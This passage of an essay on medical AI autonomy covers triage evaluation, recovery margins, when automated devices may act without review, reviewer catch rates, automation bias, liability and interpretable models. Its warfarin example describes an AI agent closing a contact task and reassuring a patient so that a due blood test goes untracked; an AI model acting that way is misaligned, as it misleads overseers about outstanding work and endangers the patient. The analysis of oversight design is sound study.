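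Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the original cases. On the cases that defined the emergency rate, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer and banned questions. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients might describe them and let the models answer freely, the under-triage rate rose to 50%. With the rewritten cases and a single-letter answer, it was 21%. Every free answer scored as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring grouped with advice to go within 24 to 48 hours.

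They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so its 52% may be accurate for the test it was given. But a rate that changes this much with the test format can't be used to estimate how often the service misdirects people at home. The same-day answers also show why severity needs finer grades than right and wrong. Seeing a doctor today is much safer than waiting two days, but it may still be too late for someone whose breathing is failing.

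Later models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. There were 50 responses per model, so the 8% is four mistakes.

### Undoing an action and rescuing a patient

The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone can step in. Liu and Liu stress the difference between the reversibility of a single action and the recoverability of the patient's care as a whole.

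Care can be recoverable even when an operation is irreversible. Surgeons can't put back a thyroid gland, but the patient can usually live well on hormone tablets. It is easier to overlook the opposite case, where an action is easy to reverse but the harm it may cause is not. Anyone can rebook a postponed blood test in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient who has a stroke before anyone realises that the test never happened.

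Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity for rescue the recovery margin, and give it at least three parts:

- Biological reserve is whether the patient's body can still respond to treatment.
- Operational reserve is whether staff can monitor, reach and treat the patient soon enough.
- Epistemic reserve is whether someone has enough reliable information to see that something is wrong and decide what to do.

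They advise against adding these into a single score, because plenty of one cannot make up for a dangerous lack of another. For example, a nearby hospital cannot help a patient with internal bleeding if nobody knows about the bleeding.

Their main example is a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so patients need regular measurements of their INR, a number that rises as the blood clots more slowly. This patient has had clots in his veins, his results have been stable, and he is travelling when the next test is due. An AI agent working under a protocol that a clinician approved takes four steps:

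1. It moves the test to a slightly later date.
2. It continues his authorised dose.
3. It tells him, truthfully, that his last result was in the target range.
4. It closes the task of contacting him, since it has now done so.

Each step may be defensible if the protocol allows the delay and monitoring continues. But closing the task may remove the only reminder about the test, and perhaps nobody is responsible for the new date. The patient hears that his result was good and sees no reason to ask.

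To extend Liu and Liu's example, suppose he picks up an infection abroad and a local doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin. His biological reserve shrinks as his INR climbs. His operational reserve is low because the clinic can't reach him. His epistemic reserve has been falling since his last test, because the result becomes a less reliable guide to the current state of his blood as it ages. When he starts to bleed, his record will still show a normal INR and a completed task.

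Liu and Liu propose a ledger of obligations, in which the test stays open, with a deadline and a named owner, until a result arrives and someone reviews it. Software separate from the agent monitors the deadline. If time is running short and nobody has confirmed the test, it withdraws the agent's permission to postpone the test again or change the dose, and alerts the anticoagulation clinic. The agent may keep trying to contact the patient. Only a clinician can restore the agent's permissions, after taking responsibility and reassessing the patient.

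Under such a system, the limits of a no-go zone could change with the patient's circumstances. The agent could manage warfarin alone while the INR results were recent and the patient could be reached, and lose that authority when either changed. The idea is attractive, but Liu and Liu have not tested it, and nobody has established how old an INR result should be before the agent has to stop. The remedy also depends on having a clinic to alert, and the places that would gain most from an agent may not have one.

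### The value of waiting

Economists have a more general argument for caution before irreversible acts. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. A developer who waits can still build later, but can't restore the wilderness after building if it turns out to have been more valuable. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more before deciding.

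A hypothetical patient has a growth on one kidney that is equally likely to be malignant or harmless. Removing the kidney is worth 10 points to the patient if the growth is malignant and -8 points if it is harmless. Operating today is worth 1 point on average (half of 10 minus half of 8). Never operating is worth 0, so a program that compared only these two options would operate.

Now suppose that a biopsy can settle the question in two weeks, and that the delay reduces the benefit of surgery by 1 point if the growth is malignant. The surgeon operates only on malignant growths, which is worth 4.5 points on average (half of 9). Waiting two weeks and operating without a biopsy would be worth only 0.5 points, so the information is worth 4 points. If surgeons could put a kidney back without any loss to the patient, they could operate at once and reverse the mistakes later, so they would have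 no reason to wait.

In this example, however, waiting stops being worthwhile once a patient with a malignant growth loses more than 8 of the 10 points because of the delay. Bernanke (1980) argues for a similar rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the firm could expect to gain by waiting for new information. In more complicated settings, the case for caution can also fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*.

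A no-go zone forces this kind of wait, because the AI cannot act until a clinician has looked at the case. The wait helps only if the clinician learns or notices something that changes the decision and the patient can safely wait that long.

### Why a defibrillator may act alone

If severity and irreversibility were the only criteria, automatic defibrillators should be among the first machines barred from acting alone, because shocking the wrong rhythm or failing to give a needed shock could be fatal. When a person collapses, a bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. If it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, a fully automatic model delivers the shock by itself. Other models ask the bystander to press a button, but a bystander following a voice prompt is not giving a clinician's approval.

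Few people would want to forbid automated defibrillators, because a person in cardiac arrest loses some chance of survival with every minute. An ambulance crew could learn more about the heart rhythm than the device does, but by then it might be too late to save the patient.

The right comparison is therefore between the expected harm of acting now and the expected harm of waiting for a person. It needs four quantities:

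- q is the share of the machine's proposed actions that are wrong.
- H is the average harm of a wrong action.
- D is the average harm that the delay does to a patient who needed the action.
- c is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops in time.

If the machine acts at once, the expected harm per action is q × H. If it waits, patients who needed the action suffer from the delay, and some wrong actions still get past the reviewer, so the expected harm is (1 − q) × D + q × (1 − c) × H. Subtracting the harm that occurs either way leaves a simple condition. Acting alone does less harm when

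q × c × H < (1 − q) × D.

The left side is the harm that review would prevent, and the right side is the harm that the delay would cause. If reviewers sometimes block correct actions, the resulting harm belongs on the right side too.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a defibrillator acting alone shocks 1,000 people, 20 of them by mistake, and that half of those 20 die because of the shock. That is 10 deaths. Suppose also that if the device waited eight minutes for an ambulance crew, 40% of the people who needed the shock would die because of the wait. The delay would then cause 392 deaths, even if the crew caught every mistake. Waiting would save more lives only if the device were wrong more than about 44% of the time.

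With a margin this wide, a regulator can allow the device without knowing its error rate precisely. Even people who think a death caused by a machine's action is worse than a death caused by delay would have to count it as about 40 times worse to prefer waiting. Wu and colleagues argue that the duty to do no harm includes considering the harm of leaving things as they are, and the defibrillator illustrates why. For some decisions, such as withdrawing life support, the case for a human decision may not depend on this calculation.

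The supervision available can change whether a device belongs in a no-go zone. If a remote cardiologist could check each rhythm within seconds, and the delay killed only 0.5% of the people who needed a shock, waiting would cause about 5 deaths and prevent up to 10. The same device would then belong in a no-go zone if the cardiologist caught more than half of the errors.

Prescription renewals usually have a much narrower margin. Suppose a program approves 100,000 renewals, 100 of them are inappropriate, and one in ten of those would cause serious harm. A doctor who catches half of the inappropriate renewals prevents five cases of serious harm. If the doctor signs within a day, almost everyone still has tablets left and the delay might seriously harm one person, so review is better. If the clinic takes three weeks and patients run out of tablets, the delay might seriously harm ten, so the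 program should act alone. Slow clinics can therefore have a stronger case for automation than fast ones, though hiring another doctor might be better than either automation or slow review.

Assuming that software will fail helps in working out how bad a failure would be. But if q is 1, no patient ever needed the action, so the right side of the condition is zero and no machine, including the defibrillator, should ever act. To decide whether to allow a use, a regulator needs a realistic error rate and an estimate of what patients lose by waiting.

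### When the harmful act is an omission

A missed cancer referral is harder to judge because nothing appears to have happened. In another invented example, a clinic uses software to sort 10,000 patients who report possible symptoms of cancer, 100 of whom have it. The software refers 1,500 people to a specialist, including 95 of those with cancer. It tells the other 8,500, including five with cancer, that they don't need a referral.

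The software either refers a patient or decides not to, and waiting for a doctor's approval has different consequences in each case. If referrals wait, the delay falls on the 95 people who most need to be seen. A wrong referral leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry, although too many will lengthen the queue for everyone. If decisions not to refer wait instead, the delay harms almost nobody, because nearly all of those patients are healthy. But wrongly deciding not to refer someone could be fatal. So there is a good case for letting the software refer patients by itself while a person checks the patients it would turn away.

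IMDRF's 2025 document includes a worked example of a program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. It shows a clinician only the patients above a threshold, so the program alone decides about everyone below it. IMDRF acknowledges that the program could miss some patients and that the harm might appear much later. It still considers the risk fairly low, which is reasonable because prediabetes isn't urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would be much more dangerous if it were used to detect a fast-growing cancer.

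Checking all 8,500 patients at five minutes each would take about 700 hours, and a tired reviewer might find only two of the five cancers. The same hours would provide about 1,400 half-hour appointments. If one in 100 of the patients seen had cancer, 14 people would get a diagnosis sooner. Whether that would do more good than finding two cancers that might otherwise go unnoticed for months depends on how fast the cancers grow and how long the queue is.

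Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, discussed this kind of trade-off with 31 developers, pathologists, patient representatives and other experts. Their example was an AI system that examines cells from the gullet for changes that can precede cancer. Participants worried about an overloaded health service that refused to automate, and one said that "Humans should not always stay in the loop." Most still wanted pathologists to oversee the most difficult cases. These workshop opinions do not show whether automation would find more cancers, but they are a reminder that doctors who spend time on review have less time for other patients.

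Any doctor can reverse a decision not to refer by making the referral the next day, but the recovery margin shrinks in the meantime. The tumour grows, nobody has booked an appointment, and the record now contains a reassuring note that may mislead the next doctor. Liu and Liu point out that an omission may leave no event for a monitoring system to detect, and that reassurance can affect whether people seek help even after someone corrects it.

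Their idea of keeping obligations open suggests a safeguard that would take less work than checking everyone. The software could contact each patient it turned away after three weeks and refer anyone who still had symptoms. If four of the five people with cancer still had symptoms and replied, the clinic would miss one cancer instead of the three that would remain after the doctor's review. The other four would be referred three weeks late, and there would be some extra referrals. A regulator could then let software turn patients away alone only where the clinic follows them up, and make this a no-go zone elsewhere. Follow-up would not help people whose symptoms fade while the tumour grows, so the regulator would first need to know how common that is for the particular cancer.

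## Would a human reviewer catch the error?

The calculations about prescription renewals assumed that a doctor stops half of the inappropriate ones. That figure matters because waiting for review protects patients well if reviewers catch 90% of a system's errors, but delays their care for almost no benefit if reviewers catch 5%.

### Five steps between an error and a rescue

To catch an error, a reviewer needs time to examine the output, enough information to judge it, and the authority to reject it. The reviewer must then notice the error and reject the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. It warns that organisations that assign responsibility without control create only an illusion of human oversight.

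A reviewer catches an error only if every step of the review succeeds, so the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose software prepares 10,000 medication orders a month, and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. The doctor has time to read 80% of the orders properly, including 160 of the wrong ones. For 120 of these (75%), the record contains what she would need to know. She notices 84 of those errors (70%), has the authority to change 80 (95%), and acts on 72 (90%). She therefore catches 36% of the errors.

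With q and c again standing for the error rate and the catch rate, the error rate that remains after review is

q × (1 − c).

Here that is 2% × 0.64, or 1.28%, so 128 wrong orders still reach patients each month. Even if the doctor noticed every error she had the time and information to judge, 97 would get through, because being more alert doesn't help when, for example, a blood test is missing.

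### Why rare errors are harder to spot

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises a related concern about software that sorts mammograms by risk before radiologists see them. When a pile contains more cancers than usual, radiologists may unknowingly change how readily they call an image abnormal.

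Part of this is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones seem odd to the reviewer. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, 220 of every 1,000 outputs will seem odd, and 180 of those will be wrong. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, about 51 will seem odd, and only about one of those will be wrong. A doctor who spent ten minutes checking each of the 51 would work for more than eight hours to find one error. Most doctors would stop checking long before that.

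Better software can therefore lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one version is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, which leaves 20 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs. The next version is wrong only 2% of the time, but the reviewers have relaxed and now catch 20%, which leaves 16. Uncaught errors fall by only 20%, even though the software makes 60% fewer mistakes. Patients are still better off, but a hospital that assumed the old catch rate would have expected only eight uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs.

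### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

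*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share of mammograms inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These enormous drops compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap is help that the right suggestions gave. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. A wrong BI-RADS category is also a milder failure than a missed cancer. On missed cancers, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly marked a cancer case as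 clear. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so it seems that many of the errors happened before readers had anything to judge.

Experience may protect some reviewers completely on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which software had sometimes flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. This is thin evidence because each group had so few readers. It also concerns only false alarms, where an expert can check the exact spot the software flagged. An expert has no such spot to check when the software wrongly gives the all-clear.

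Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

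These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians in the faulty-advice group got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Even that figure probably overstates how well they catch errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the rest had no bad advice to resist.

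*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial. 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy, plus traffic-light and numerical ratings of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

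That is encouraging, but the traffic light does part of the reviewer's job by flagging doubtful recommendations. If other models can be used to detect these, a hospital could have software hold them back automatically. The light will also stay green when all the models make the same error, which is when a human check would be most valuable.

It is unclear whether reviewers in ordinary practice would do better or worse than those in these experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and half of the cases contained errors, so they had more time and more reason for suspicion than someone approving renewals between appointments. But their mistakes could not harm real patients, and a doctor who knows the patient may remember something that contradicts the software.

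### Does relying on AI wear skill away?

Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners, so a reviewer's skill matters, and using AI may weaken that skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

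If the AI caused this drop, it did so quickly and in experienced doctors. But the study didn't randomise patients, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness could explain some of the difference. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so the doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight things, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

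The worry is greater for people who have never worked without AI. A radiologist who trains by approving software's reports may never build the independent judgement needed to approve them. Having clinicians handle some cases unaided is a sensible precaution, because it keeps them in practice and lets the hospital measure how well they do. However, the patients in those cases miss any benefit the AI would have brought.

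### What would count as a real check?

Lawmakers who require human review have to define it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a draft bill that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026 tries to define review in more detail. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and was free to change or reject it.

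Five practices do not count under the draft. Each one leaves a gap that the evidence or simple arithmetic can explain.

1. Checking a sample of the outputs. A clinic that reviews one renewal in 20 will catch about 5% of the errors at best, however good its reviewers are. Sampling is still a good way to estimate how often the software is wrong.
2. Checking after the output has reached the patient. The physician who supervised AMIE in Boston could safely correct errors after the chat because the patients were still there. A patient at home may already have taken the tablets.
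3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete. A complete form can contain the wrong dose. The eye-tracking study suggests that radiologists can drift towards this kind of check without meaning to, since they looked less closely once the software had reported nothing.
4. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. A doctor who runs out of time then lets the error through, whereas under a rule that requires approval the same doctor causes a delay. The physicians in Pakistan often accepted wrong advice even though they had to write their own answers, and people who need do nothing to accept it would probably accept it more often.
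5. Review by someone who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that users defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check for themselves.

This is a good list, and it would rule out much of what hospitals might otherwise call oversight. But a review can follow it and still fail. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists were looking at a specific image and had full authority to disagree, yet even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

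A hospital could measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors among the real outputs and withdrawing any approved ones before they take effect. Airports already test their staff this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might keep reviewers alert. Realistic errors are hard to create, because people tend to invent mistakes they can recognise, and the software's worst mistakes may be ones nobody has thought of.

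### How liability shapes the reviewer

A reviewer who notices an error may still have reasons to let it pass. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means writing a justification for skipping the biopsy, reassuring the patient, and facing a possible lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. Even if the doctor is sure of her own reading, she may find it easier to order the biopsy.

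Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might treat such a doctor. In their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nonalgorithmic reports that 56.3% sided with the patient who was suing when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The figure fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. That is lower than with no AI, but the difference could easily be chance.

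A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept flags she doesn't believe, which would lead to extra scans and biopsies for her patients. The third result suggests that hospitals could address this fairly cheaply by recording how often a tool raises false alarms, so that a court can hear about it.

In the second study, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. Jurors may therefore be more lenient towards doctors who form their own opinion first, which is also a defence against automation bias. This takes longer, because the doctor reads every scan twice.

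In both studies, ordinary adults read about a case. Real jurors listen to expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many malpractice claims never reach a jury. But a reviewer's behaviour depends on what she fears a jury would do, so even mistaken beliefs about jurors could affect patients.

The Utah draft would presume that a clinician who relied on a wrong output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page, the aim is to place responsibility "where the real decision was made". A doctor who has ten seconds to check each output makes very little of that decision. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think that relying on clinicians in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and they are surely right when the check is nominal.

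### Do doctors and AI do better together?

So far the reviewer has only been able to help. But people also overrule software that was right. If o is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones, the error rate after review becomes

q × (1 − c) + (1 − q) × o,

and review reduces the number of errors only if q × c is greater than (1 − q) × o. With software that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches half of its errors, review prevents five errors per 1,000 outputs. It creates more than it prevents as soon as the reviewer wrongly overrules about one correct output in 200. The more accurate the software, the less room the reviewer has for mistakes of this kind.

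This may explain the main pattern in the research. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies, on tasks from classifying images to predicting house prices. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. In medicine, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

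Physicians can gain little from access to an AI model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for physicians with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, with prompts from the researchers, scored 92%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, tested a different way for doctors and the model to work together. They used the same cases with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they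 gave their own answer before seeing the model's, and 85% when they saw the model's first. The model alone averaged 87%, too close to the teams' scores to distinguish in this trial. The new workflow had removed most of the drop in scores from including a doctor.

The trial also showed that two opinions are hard to keep independent. When the doctor answered first, the model's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A hospital that uses either doctors or software to check the other should probably hide each one's answer until both have finished.

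Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first themselves. This seems to conflict with the jurors' preference for doctors who read the scan beforehand. Seeing the model's answer early helps when the model is right, as it usually was in this trial. An independent first reading should matter most when the model is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test this. In the group that answered first, consulting the model lowered the score for these decisions in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

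### Forbid the use, or remove the reviewer?

The American Medical Association holds that physicians have to stay in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Few would today. But the association's position assumes that physicians' involvement makes care safer, and reviewers' poor record of catching errors casts doubt on that. People who share this doubt have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

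If human reviewers don't reliably catch an AI system's errors, one possible conclusion is that regulators should forbid uses that rely on their review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue for the main premise, that clinicians cannot serve as a failsafe. But the conclusion needs three more premises. The first is that the system is too dangerous to use without review, which a low catch rate doesn't show. Defibrillators, for example, save lives without a reviewer. The second is that the review can't be fixed, although the trials of traffic lights and better workflows suggest that hospitals can improve it. The third is that patients would be at least as well off with whatever replaces the system, which is doubtful where the replacement is a three-week wait.

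A no-go zone may not prevent errors, because software in one may still prepare orders for a doctor to sign. If the doctor signs everything, patients get the same errors as they would if the software acted alone. Anyone who thinks review is worthless should therefore want a stricter rule, such as requiring the doctor to decide before seeing the software's answer.

The other conclusion is that if human review adds nothing, hospitals should remove it. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, comes close to this. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a cognitive task, adding a physician to correct it is likely to make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.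 As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) points out, Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in it and in OpenAI.

Their argument depends on AI outperforming physicians in real care, but most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, as they acknowledge. In one comparison they cite, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that doing better on measurable steps does not always improve patients' health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The model advised clinicians, so the trial can't show what the model would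 have achieved alone, but it does show that a better process can leave outcomes unchanged.

The best support for the essay is probably a 2023 trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56. Much of that advantage must come from not waiting for appointments. The trial is strong evidence against slow care, but it had no group in which a human promptly reviewed the AI's advice, so it doesn't show whether adding a reviewer would have made the results worse.

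Emanuel and his co-authors also cite the loss of skill among endoscopists as a reason to expect physicians to fall further behind. Doctors who have lost skill make poor reviewers, but a hospital that removes them has nobody to take over when the software fails.

The essay is more convincing about the trend. Everett and colleagues used GPT-4, and far stronger models now exist. As q falls, there will be more tasks where a reviewer creates more errors than they prevent.

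Even then, counting errors is not enough, because most of the team studies give a trivial mistake the same weight as a fatal one, or nearly the same. Suppose that software alone would make 400 errors in 10,000 cases, 20 of them severe, and that a reviewer catches 30% of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs. The total rises to 472, so by this measure the software does better without the reviewer. But suppose the severe errors are often glaring, like a tenfold overdose, so that the reviewer catches 16 of the 20, and only two of the wrong overrides cause severe errors. The reviewer has then cut severe errors from 20 to six while adding 72 errors overall, and most patients would prefer that result.

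If severe errors are subtle instead, the reviewer may catch none of them, and the case for removing the reviewer is much stronger. Whether severe errors are obvious or subtle will differ between, say, drug doses and mammograms, and the trials of faulty advice have not reported catch rates by severity. A hospital can also limit the damage from wrong overrides by letting the reviewer hold an output and send it to a second clinician, but not replace it alone. A short delay would do little harm in the case of the overdose, but there is no time for a second clinician when a stopped heart needs a shock.

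## Must anyone be able to see why the system decided as it did?

A reviewer might catch more errors if the software also gave its reasons. Those reasons could also help a patient decide whether to accept a treatment, or help an investigator work out why a patient died. But some reasons come from the model's own calculation, while others come from a separate method that tries to reconstruct it.

### A points score and a heat map

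Doctors use the Phoenix Sepsis Score to decide whether a child with an infection has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction that damages the child's organs. The score adds points for trouble in the lungs, circulation, clotting and nervous system, and a total of 2 or more means sepsis. For example, a platelet count below 100,000 per microlitre adds one point, and a moderately high blood lactate level adds another.

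This score is an interpretable model because a doctor can follow the whole calculation. Suppose a child scores 2 from these two results, but the laboratory reports that the platelets clumped in the tube. Clumping makes the count falsely low, so the doctor can remove that point, see that the total drops to 1 and order another blood test.

A doctor who knows how the Phoenix score works can also see what it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose measurements happen to match at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both patients the same prediction. The doctor will know to compare today's Phoenix total with yesterday's.

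Now suppose a neural network reads the same child's chest X-ray and reports a 90% probability of pneumonia. It calculated that figure by passing thousands of pixels through millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation. Other software can then produce a heat map. One method covers a small square of the X-ray, runs the network again and records how far the probability falls, then repeats this for each square. If covering a square at the base of the right lung lowers the probability from 90% to 55%, the software colours that square red.

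The heat map is a post-hoc explanation. It shows which parts of the image affect the answer, but not what the network responded to there. The red patch might contain pneumonia, the edge of the heart and a faint pattern left by the X-ray machine. Other post-hoc methods fit a second, simpler model that imitates the network. Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, describes these explanations as the second model's best guesses about the first.

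Some systems are only partly interpretable. IDx-DR has separate detectors for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and combines their results. An engineer can check what each detector found, even though the detectors are opaque. Every part of a 400-item score could be inspected, but few doctors could follow it during a busy shift.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only interpretable models?

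The best-known case for interpretable models is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. Her argument has three main premises.

1. When an error could do serious harm, people need to be able to check the model's reasoning.
2. A post-hoc explanation does not let them do so reliably. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are.
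3. An interpretable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one, at least when the data are meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.

Rudin concludes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well.

A well-known case from pneumonia care supports her. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided not to use it, because it might have learned the same pattern,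 along with others they couldn't see. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues showed that a newer kind of interpretable model predicted these deaths about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with. Doctors could see the asthma effect in it and remove it.

The third premise is much weaker for images, where it is hard to specify what the model should look for. Mishra argues that interpretable models depend on human understanding of a disease, so they will keep up with opaque ones only if that understanding grows as fast as data and computing power. The argument seems right for tasks like reading retinal images, though Rudin and others have built interpretable image models that compare parts of a picture with known examples.

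Suppose an opaque model finds 95% of cases of a disease and the best interpretable model finds 90%. The interpretable model would miss another 50 of every 1,000 people who have the disease, so choosing it is justified only if being able to follow its reasoning prevents more harm than those missed diagnoses cause. Rudin's rule doesn't settle this choice, because it applies only when the interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one.

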